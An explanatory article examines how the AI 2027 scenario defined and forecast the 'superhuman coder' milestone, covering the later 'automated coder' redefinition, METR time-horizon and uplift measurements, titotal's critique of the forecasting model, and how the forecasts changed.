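# The "superhuman coder" milestone in AI 2027: definition, measurement and use in forecasting

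## What AI 2027 meant by a superhuman coder

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027 in April 2025 as a scenario of the next few years of artificial intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group after leaving OpenAI, led the work. The other main contributors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts as a readable story. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents that become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and the faster research leads to superintelligence within about a year. The year in the title was never a firm prediction, as Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, with 2027 still the single most likely year.

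*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides progress toward superintelligence into four milestones. A superhuman coder (SC) does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough that the company can run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing what to study. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has a lead over the best human researcher that is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence has a comparable lead in every cognitive task. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches the SC in March 2027, the SAR in August, the SIAR in November and superintelligence in December.

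In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the date to watch is when AI research becomes automated, because capabilities might improve very quickly from then on. Kokotajlo and Lifland split that research into choosing experiments and implementing them, and they started with coding because they expected AI to take over implementation first. There is a huge amount of code to train on, developers can generate more, and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running. In their main scenario, elite human scientists are still in charge when the superhuman coder arrives, and each directs large teams of agents.

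The forecasts use two measures. The first is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, takes the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the length of each task, and then measures how often an AI succeeds at tasks of various lengths. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds on average four times in five at tasks that take people 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had this time horizon. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) adds the condition that the AI must finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would.

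The other measure, the progress multiplier, applies to research rather than tasks. It is how many times faster a company makes algorithmic progress with AI help than without it, while its computing power stays roughly fixed. A multiplier of 5 means the company makes five weeks' progress in one week. The multiplier can be far smaller than the speed-up in coding, because experiments still take time to run however fast someone writes them.

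### The definition, clause by clause

Lifland and Jurkovic's formal definition sets several conditions. The company must be able to run the whole workforce of agents on 5% of its compute, roughly the share they expected AI companies to be spending on research automation by then. There must be 30 times as many agents as the company has human research engineers. Each agent must complete coding tasks, on average, at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. Speed means elapsed time per task, so an agent can be faster by writing code more quickly or by needing fewer attempts. Together, the agents must cover every researcher's area of expertise.

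The definition covers the coding tasks in AI research, such as implementing an experiment. Humans still come up with the experiments and decide which to prioritize. AI 2027 guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) of a median researcher at a leading company, but did not make this a condition.

A company with 200 research engineers would have a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its compute to run 6,000 agents, each of which finishes in one working day a job that would take the company's best engineer 30 working days.

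In a correction of December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic put the company's coding labour at the equivalent of 27,000 times the parallel labour, rather than the 900 times suggested by multiplying 30 by 30, because making workers faster helps more than adding the same multiple of workers. One engineer at 30 times the ordinary speed can do a six-week job in a day, but thirty engineers at ordinary speed cannot, because some parts of the job have to wait for others and the engineers have to coordinate. The correction therefore assumes that it takes *s*² ordinary workers to match one worker who is *s* times faster. Each agent then counts as 30² = 900 workers, and 30 agents for every engineer count as 30 × 900 = 27,000. For the company of 200, that is the equivalent of 5.4 million engineers working in parallel, all as good as its best.

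The exponent is an assumption, and the total is sensitive to it; an exponent of 1.5 would give about 4,900. The definition stays the same, but the estimated time to meet it changes. Lifland had guessed a median of 6.9 months for making a capable agent fast and cheap enough to qualify, while the corrected arithmetic gives 0.7 years on one set of data and 1.9 years on another.

### Looser versions

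Lifland and Jurkovic word the definition differently in different parts of their forecast. In the summary, they describe an AI that can do "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", much faster and more cheaply. (An AGI company is one trying to build artificial general intelligence.) Later, when they work out what time horizon a superhuman coder would need, they describe an AI that does as good a job as all of a company's programmers combined.

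A requirement to do "any" coding task is stricter than one to reach a given speed "on average", and whether an agent meets the average can depend on how it is calculated. Suppose an agent does nine jobs in ten at 50 times human speed and never finishes the tenth. Its average speed is 45 times human speed, well above the requirement, but it fails if completion times are averaged, because one job never ends.

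Kokotajlo and Lifland count agents against "human researchers", while the timelines forecast counts them against research engineers. If the 200 engineers belong to a research staff of 500, the company needs 15,000 agents instead of 6,000. The tidiest definition is in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), where an SC is as productive on its own as a company whose coders are all as good as the best one, each sped up 30 times and copied 30 times. This definition compares total output, so a job the AI cannot do counts against it in proportion to how much output is lost.

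Critics have used the term even more loosely. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) describes the SC as an AI that does the job of an AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. An AI researcher's job includes deciding what to study, so this description is much closer to the SAR. The mistake is understandable, because Lifland and Jurkovic themselves write at one point that an SC must be 30 times faster and cheaper than "the best human researchers". titotal's criticism is aimed at the forecasting model, and most of it does not depend on this description.

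### Is it well defined?

A forecast of a milestone's date is worth little unless the milestone passes four tests. It should be well defined, so that two people with all the facts would agree on whether an AI meets it. It should be measurable, so that someone can tell how far current systems are from it. It should be resolvable, so that someone could establish that it had arrived, at the time or soon after. And it should be informative, so that we learn something from its arrival about what comes next. Definition and resolution depend on wording and access, and they can be judged from the AI 2027 authors' own texts.

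Some of the vagueness is harmless. The thresholds are relative to the company, so a firm that doubles its engineering staff doubles the number of agents it needs, and the same AI could be an SC at a small firm but not at a large one with equal compute. Lifland and Jurkovic also don't say whether the best engineer has AI help during the comparison. But modest differences in the threshold hardly move the date, because the threshold is so high and costs have been falling so fast. In the two trends behind the December 2025 correction, the parallel labour that a given budget can buy grows 100-fold in four months, or 60-fold in nine. At those rates, going from 6,000 agents to 15,000 takes one to two months.

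The boundary between implementing and prioritising is a harder problem. Dan Schwarz raises it in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025), on behalf of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the timelines forecast and expected the SC later than the other contributors did. Schwarz accepts that humans set the research direction. But even a settled assignment such as "Optimize this kernel" (speeding up a small, heavily used piece of code) requires decisions about which approach to try first, which agent does what, and how to combine the pieces.

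The numbers in the definition make this worse. With 6,000 agents to 200 engineers, each human has 30 agents, and each agent does a full day of the best engineer's work in 16 minutes. If a human had to choose the next step after every such job, they would face a decision about every half minute. So an SC has to make nearly all the small choices itself, and AI 2027 seems to assume this. One of its intermediate steps toward the SC is building software from a vague, high-level description, with no tests supplied. That answers part of Schwarz's objection, but it makes a good deal of prioritisation part of "coding".

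It is unclear how much of AI research counts as coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe research as the same cycle of idea, draft and trial nested at every scale, but their description doesn't identify the scale at which implementation stops. For example, "make this training run cheaper" might be a request to tidy some code or to invent a new algorithm. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an outside commentary on the scenario, says AI 2027 has too little on the specific activities that make up AI research and development. A list of those activities would resolve much of the uncertainty about what counts as coding.

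The definition works for clear cases. A 2025 coding assistant was clearly not a superhuman coder, while an AI that could build whatever any researcher asked for, thousands of jobs at a time, would qualify under every wording. Informed people could still disagree about an AI that codes superbly but needs a human to choose between approaches.

### Who could tell that it had arrived?

The forecast is for the date when the leading company develops an SC internally. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that companies' internal systems would by then be between a week and six months ahead of their public ones, so outsiders would recognize an SC late even if they could test every product on release. Outsiders would also need to know the company's compute budget, the number of its research engineers, the cost of running an agent, and how long the best engineer takes to complete a fair sample of internal work.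 Companies know the first three but seldom publish them. The last may not exist anywhere, since no company has much reason to let its best engineer spend six weeks on a job that an agent finished in a day. The definition also concerns what a company *could* run on 5% of its compute, and a company may never actually run 6,000 agents in that way.

Benchmarks could not solve this problem in 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic divided the path to the SC into steps, such as handling a codebase of half a million lines, and gave each a measurable milestone. In a footnote, they conceded that no existing benchmark could resolve these predictions, because AIs would have saturated all the relevant ones by that point. They thought it plausible that someone would create better ones.

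Epoch AI, a research institute, studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates totaled more than 24 hours for 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. The results are useful evidence of a trend, but they come from one public project and don't show whether agents could do the work alone.

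### The automated coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project changed its headline milestone to the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. According to a footnote, an AC placed in the company as it is today, and running on 5% of the company's compute, would be as productive alone as the human coders would be without any AI. The AI Futures Project considered the AC a more appropriate milestone than the superhuman coder and described the difference as a "weaker efficiency requirement". It dropped the thirtyfold thresholds from the definition of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) too.

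The new requirement is much weaker. The company of 200 now needs agents that match the output of its 200 engineers, whereas an SC had to match 5.4 million copies of the best one. The change also solves some of the earlier problems. The humans in the comparison explicitly have no AI help, and nobody has to time the best engineer or choose an exponent.

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the AC as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader asked in the comments how anyone would know, since there might never be a moment when the preference was clear. The preference is hard to observe because companies can keep both and so don't face the choice. Engineers may remain well worth their salaries long after the AC arrives, so keeping them doesn't show that it hasn't arrived, and companies may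 lay them off earlier for ordinary financial reasons. A company's preference would also depend on severance costs, security and the loss of people who know its systems, none of which is a fact about AI. The length of time matters too, since a company might manage without its engineers for a week but not for a year.

Another reader, commenting on a later update from the AI Futures Project, objected to using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, to judge when a company could do without them. If engineers must personally do 2% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the engineers are 50 times faster, but a company without them finishes nothing. Someone replied that AIs are taking over more and more of the work in a continuous transition, so uplift is reasonable to extrapolate. That may well be right for forecasting, but it would not help anyone decide whether the AC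 had already arrived, because the missing 2% hardly shows in the uplift figure.

The AC is still the easier of the two to resolve, at least for the company itself. A company could take away one team's AI tools for a few months, give another team's projects to agents alone, and compare what got done. It could also just ask its managers whether they would sooner give up the AI tools or the human coders, though their answers would reflect any biases about how much AI helps them, and estimates of current uplift in 2026 ranged from 1.04 times to 4 times. Unless the company publishes the result, the AC is no easier for outsiders, who have to judge from proxies, chiefly the time horizon. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does.

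## How the arrival date was modelled, and titotal's critique

The time horizon required for full coding automation has been uncertain since the first forecast. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic each chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder (SC), and their choices differed by a factor of more than 80. Their forecast arrival dates were still close, largely because of the curve they assumed AI progress would follow.

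### The time-horizon method

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. In METR's data, horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024 on. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9. They then counted the doublings between 15 minutes and the required horizon and converted that number into months.

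The conversion depends on whether the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, as in exponential growth, or shrinks, as in superexponential growth. For the superexponential case, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, so the first three would take 4.5, 4.05 and about 3.6 months. Lifland gave each case a 45% chance, while Jurkovic gave exponential growth 50% and superexponential growth 40%. Both assigned the remaining 10% to the doubling time getting longer.

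The forecasters then made three adjustments. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to meet the definition, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. They also accounted for AI speeding up AI research. In Lifland's median case, the progress multiplier rises from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when the SC arrives (5.5 for Jurkovic). The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, which makes up half of AI progress. The other half, growth in computing power, doesn't speed up, so a multiplier of 8.5 makes overall progress (8.5 + 1) / 2 = 4.75 times as fast.

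Because of this adjustment, horizons accelerate even in the runs that Lifland and Jurkovic called exponential. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes AI's speedup of research, which occurs in every run, from doublings becoming inherently easier, which occurs only in the superexponential runs. The simulation repeats the calculation many times, drawing most inputs at random from each forecaster's ranges, and the forecast is the resulting spread of dates.

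### What horizon does a superhuman coder need?

Lifland thought that AIs could probably automate large coding projects once they could fairly consistently do real work that takes people six months. But METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback, and the people METR timed were not the very best engineers and did not know the code. When resolving issues in METR's own repositories, METR's testers had taken 5 to 18 times longer than people who knew the code. Lifland therefore raised the requirement on METR's scale to 10 years, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years.

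Jurkovic's median was a horizon of 1.5 months. METR's human testers scored a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might beat people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years. The two forecasters may also have had different milestones in mind. Jurkovic expected an AI with a one-month horizon to automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues, which is a lower bar than doing all the coding.

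All these figures are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year and 160 to a month. Ten years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon of a quarter of an hour, and it takes about 16.3 doublings to get there. Jurkovic's 240 hours is 960 times the start, or 9.9 doublings. At a constant pace, *n* doublings take 4.5 × *n* months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, they take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Before any of the adjustments, the results are:

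| Required horizon | Doublings | Months at a constant pace | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (low end of Lifland's interval) | 9.3 | 41.9 | 28.1 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 9.9 | 44.6 | 29.2 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 73.3 | 36.9 |
| 1,200 years (high end of Lifland's interval) | 23.2 | 104.4 | 41.1 |

The two medians fall about 29 months apart at a constant pace, but only about 8 months apart on the superexponential curve, where even one month and 1,200 years are only 13 months apart. With this curve, forecasters can therefore disagree greatly about what a superhuman coder is and still predict similar dates. If the curve is right, the disagreement is harmless, because any AI that meets the loose standard will soon meet the strict one. If growth is closer to exponential, the vague definition adds years of uncertainty to the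 arrival date.

Lifland more or less accepted this in the 2026 AXRP interview. When the host suggested that the exact threshold hardly matters once the curve is close to infinity, Lifland agreed, but said this depends on how strongly superexponential the growth is. Lifland also said the two biggest limitations of the time-horizon approach are that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and that people disagree wildly about how capable an AI must be to automate coding. Each limitation makes the other worse, because the threshold matters most when the curve is least superexponential.

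### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts with a forecast of when AIs will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to cross the gaps between the benchmark and real work. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's central guesses for the gaps add up to about 42 months, and the FutureSearch forecasters' guesses add up to about 75. Much of the difference comes from the time AIs would need to learn to work without tests or other outside feedback, which FutureSearch put at 18 months and Lifland at 6. The method then shortens the total to account for AI's help with research, as the time-horizon method does.

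These were the median forecast dates for the SC as of April 2025. The bottom row is each forecaster's overall judgement, including factors outside the models, such as geopolitics.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The ranges were wide. Lifland's 80% interval from the time-horizon method ran from 2025 to 2039.

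Benchmarks-and-gaps also has a required horizon, but a lower one, because the later gaps account for the remaining difficulty. Lifland and Jurkovic gave identical ranges for it, with a median of about half a month. thezvi was more worried by this than titotal was, and wanted to know how two people so far apart on the final requirement had agreed exactly on the intermediate one. In their published reasoning, Lifland and Jurkovic say little more than that two to four weeks "feels about right" for the easier end of difficult coding projects.

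In May 2025 Lifland revised both models in response to Peter Johnson, an outside critic. The biggest change, accounting better for diminishing returns to software research, added 13 months to the time-horizon median. Lifland also made superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons, instead of fixing its probability at the start. The median arrival date moved from August 2027 to February 2029 for the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 for benchmarks-and-gaps.

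### titotal's objections and the replies

titotal is a computational physicist who went through the code as well as the write-up, and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in a comment that month, and the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* followed in December.

Most of the objections concern only the date, but one concerns the milestone itself. In it, titotal warned that time horizons might miss some fundamental part of what makes a good AI researcher, so an AI could do extremely well on METR's measure without being a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's next model allows for this by letting users add a further gap after the AI reaches the required horizon, but the size of that gap is still a guess.

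titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. That date depends on neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds 36 doublings, yet on this curve it delays Lifland's SC by only eight months. A Reddit user tried this in the full simulation, where the exponential runs also count. The median moved to 2035, but the peak of the distribution stayed in mid-2026.

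The AI Futures Project replied that it makes no sense to lower the starting horizon without changing anything else. If doublings get easier as horizons lengthen, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. The whole curve should shift to the right, so that a doubling takes 4.5 months only once the horizon has reached 15 minutes. On that assumption, starting at 15 nanoseconds would add about 160 years. This is a good answer about the starting point, though the original code did not work that way. It does not address the other end of the curve, where the required horizon still has little effect on the arrival date.

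### Why would longer tasks get easier?

titotal also found the arguments for superexponential growth thin. One of them was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it really was, and the authors withdrew the argument. Another was the recent speed-up in METR's trend, which could equally be a blip or the start of a faster exponential. The authors agreed that it was weak evidence.

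They rested their case on two other arguments. The first starts from what a time horizon measures, which is how long tasks take people, not how many steps the tasks involve. An infinite horizon therefore means only that the AI reliably does anything people can do, however long it takes them, not that it can do infinitely difficult things. An AI far better than people at every kind of coding would probably have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with finite resources, the horizon's growth has to become superexponential at some point.

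The other argument is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction, which carry over from one long task to the next. titotal doubted that this holds even for people, since an amateur can get through a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. There are also far fewer examples of long tasks for an AI to learn from. thezvi defended the argument, saying that anyone who can reliably sustain an effort for a year has solved most of the problems that make a ten-year effort hard.

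The argument from infinite horizons is sound, but growth could stay almost exponential until well past the SC and still be consistent with it. The forecasters considered that possible but less likely than a gradual bend. The skills argument has more bearing on the timing, but the only numbers behind it are intuitive estimates. Lifland estimated how hard various jumps in time horizon would be before working out what the estimates implied. Comparing jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. The original forecast used 10% throughout, with no uncertainty. In the worked example above, using 7% instead would delay Lifland's SC by about eight months, which is as large as the effect of his entire disagreement with Jurkovic over the threshold. Lifland has since become more confident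 in superexponential growth, telling AXRP in 2026 that it was about 90% likely, with a large spread in how strong it would be.

### The bug, the graph and the six curves

titotal ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. It implied that AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, when Jurkovic had put the benefit from AI tools at 3% to 30%. The superexponential curve also fitted METR's earlier measurements badly.

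The main cause was a bug in how the code interpolated the progress multiplier between its starting value of 1.1 and final value of 8.5. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5, so the multiplier at the midpoint should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The code interpolated the multiplier itself and got √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. When the model was run backwards in time, the bug produced multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI tools had slowed researchers down. Fixing it moved the median date about nine months later. The superexponential curve then matched METR's past data much better, and the exponential one matched its earliest points worse. The authors attributed the good match to luck, because they had never tested the model against past data before publishing it.

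Even a good match would not prove much. titotal drew six curves through METR's 11 data points, each with a plausible rationale, without endorsing any. A plain exponential like METR's own reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. If the faster recent trend continues, the dates are mid-2027 and mid-2029, and if progress levels off, AI never reaches either threshold. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited its own blog. On the plain exponential, the two forecasters' different ideas of what an SC requires shift the date by four years, about as much as switching to the faster exponential shifts it for Jurkovic's threshold.

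titotal also objected to how the model was presented. The write-up of the benchmarks-and-gaps method includes a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which puts the date when AIs match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal found that the simulation never used this fit. It used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first wrote that the write-up omitted these dates, then found them in a table and apologised. The forecasters replied that the fit had informed their judgement, but they largely agreed that the RE-Bench stage served no purpose and dropped it from their next model.

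The other complaint was about a widely shared graph of AI 2027's predicted time horizons, which didn't come from the model. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve that was supposed to make each doubling 15% easier, instead of 10%, but a second bug meant that the published line didn't show that either. Kokotajlo and Alexander had then compared new AI models with this line and presented the match as modest support for the forecast. The authors apologised, but noted that the line ran higher through 2025 than the typical path in their simulations, so the proper comparison would have made the new results look like stronger evidence for an early SC. That is a fair point about how fast horizons were growing but, as they acknowledged, it's much weaker evidence that the growth was superexponential.

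The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Together, the corrections, including the May changes, moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

### Is a rough model better than none?

titotal would not use a model to make decisions unless it had either strong conceptual support or a good record against existing data, and thought that this one had neither. titotal offered no alternative forecast and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to weigh years of study against the chance that AI transforms the profession, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that the chance is small. Its authors defended "vibes+modeling"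 as better than vibes alone. thezvi made a similar point, and thought that titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics.

The law-school example shows that people need a probability, but not that this model gives a better one than an informed guess. The result depends so heavily on the weight given to superexponential growth, itself a guess, that the simulation adds less than its detail suggests. In the June reply, which thezvi reproduces, Lifland estimated that someone who ruled out inherent superexponential growth but accepted the other assumptions would still get a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. This estimate is useful because it shows how much the forecast depends on one disputed judgement.

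Publishing the model also made it possible to find and correct errors such as the nine-month bug, which nobody could have found in a bare statement that the SC would probably arrive around 2027. titotal's criticism of the presentation is stronger, since a reader who saw the fitted curves and simulated distributions could easily think that the data had determined the dates. In December 2025 the forecast gained a disclaimer stating that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

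## How progress is measured, and how the forecasts changed

Lifland and Jurkovic had little data in April 2025. METR had published time horizons for about a dozen models, and hardly any experiments had measured how much AI sped up professional programmers. Over the next year and a half, researchers gathered far more of both kinds of data, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecast four times.

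### Time horizons since 2025

To calculate an AI's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the time a task takes people and *p* is the AI's chance of completing it, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* ln *t*

where *a* reflects the AI's ability and *b* is how sharply its chances fall as tasks get longer. The same curve gives both the 50% and the 80% horizon, and the two can be far apart. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The original SC forecast used 80% horizons, while most reports since have used 50% ones, so anyone who compares them directly can overstate progress about fivefold.

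One commenter on tdo's post took the 25 minutes as strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential curve, which showed four hours by the end of 2025. Then progress sped up. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon, at about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, expected the record to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week is at the top of the range Cotra had thought likely.

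These numbers have become much less precise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Opus 4.6 succeeded at nearly everything in the suite, so its few failures gave little evidence of where its limit lay. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long these would take a person instead of timing anyone. The problem gets worse as horizons approach the lengths forecasters think an SC needs. METR could time someone on a task as long as Jurkovic's 240 hours, but not on one as long as Lifland's ten years.

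Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose in close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizons of steadily improving AIs would grow unusually fast in the flat range, which may account for some of the acceleration that METR measured from 2024. It can't account for the growth in 2026, when the leading models were already well past 30 minutes.

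In November 2026, METR added harder tasks to its suite, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and others are open-ended and require judgement. One open-ended task asked AIs to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AIs did worse than people on another, which involved scoring philosophical arguments. The new suite can measure stronger models than the old one could, but a single time horizon now leaves out much of what the suite shows.

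### Why easily checked tasks can mislead

How well an AI does on a task depends largely on how easily it can check its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) separates software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify from the rest. Given a precise specification, an AI can write a set of tests and then revise its program until it passes them. It can make many bad decisions along the way because the tests will expose most of them. Easy checking also helps in training, since companies can automatically reward a model for correct solutions.

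As of March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that the 50% horizon on such tasks, when they need no new ideas, was between a month and several years. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, while the author had expected it to be 4 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seemed to be only a third to a half as long as on METR's suite.

With these ratios, an AI with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite would have a horizon of 240 hours on easily verified tasks and 4 to 6 hours on ordinary company work. Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder was also 240 hours, though at 80% success. So in early 2026 an AI could come close to that threshold on easily verified coding tasks, while Kokotajlo and Lifland still thought the weaker AC was more than two years away.

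Redwood Research's own trials show the same contrast. On two huge software projects, the AIs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. On an AI research task that was also easy to verify but already had a well-optimised solution, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. An SC would have to handle both kinds of work. A fast version of a well-specified experiment is easy to check, but checking an improvement to a full-scale training run can take an expensive experiment.

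In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. The result shows that a model can lead the index and still fall short at a real job, but it doesn't rule out an AC, because a research institute's work differs from an AI company's engineering.

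### How much faster do programmers work?

Coding uplift avoids some of these problems, because it measures how much AI helps with the work people actually do. METR measured it in a 2025 randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 1 / 1.19 = 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

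METR's 2026 follow-up found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The trials also studied outside developers, who may benefit less from AI than engineers at AI companies with access to unreleased models.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff gave much higher figures. Uplift was 1.25 in September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 4 in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. But the first figure is the median among people chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean, which can be much higher than a median. If five engineers answer 2, 2, 2, 8 and 16, for example, the median is 2 and the geometric mean is 4. If the second survey's median were also 2, the extra speed (uplift minus 1) would have grown fourfold, from 0.25 to 1, rather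 than twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3.

METR (2026) criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of another Anthropic survey, cited in the company's February 2026 risk report. METR also pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The AI Futures Project argues that a constant bias would distort the trend in uplift less than the level, since only a growing bias would make uplift seem to rise when it hadn't. This argument is reasonable for two rounds of the same survey, but here the respondents and the type of average may also have changed.

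One estimate is based on the amount of code merged rather than on how productive engineers say they feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that on standard economic assumptions, coding agents must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive overall. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line is equal in quality and verbosity to one written before 2025, and the low-quality code in Redwood Research's trials casts doubt on that.

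### From measurements to dates

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model starts with time horizons. A forecaster enters the current trend and the horizon that an AC would need, and the model converts these into the amount of effective compute required, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AIs take over more coding tasks along an S-shaped curve. This speeds up research, which makes effective compute grow faster. The curve levels off at 105% of tasks so that it reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute.

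The new model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than those of the models behind AI 2027. Measured against the same milestone, the shift would be somewhat larger, because the AC is easier to reach than the SC. Lifland's overall median moved back about two years, from 2030 for the SC in April 2025 to early 2032 for the AC in December.

Three months later, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reversed much of this. Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had updated its suite and tested new models, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an AC would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Opus 4.6. At a constant four months per doubling, this alone brings the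 AC about six months closer. The new threshold was a judgment that measurements of horizons could not have settled. Lifland's median was back at 2030, but for a weaker milestone than in April 2025, so Lifland still expected slower progress than at that time.

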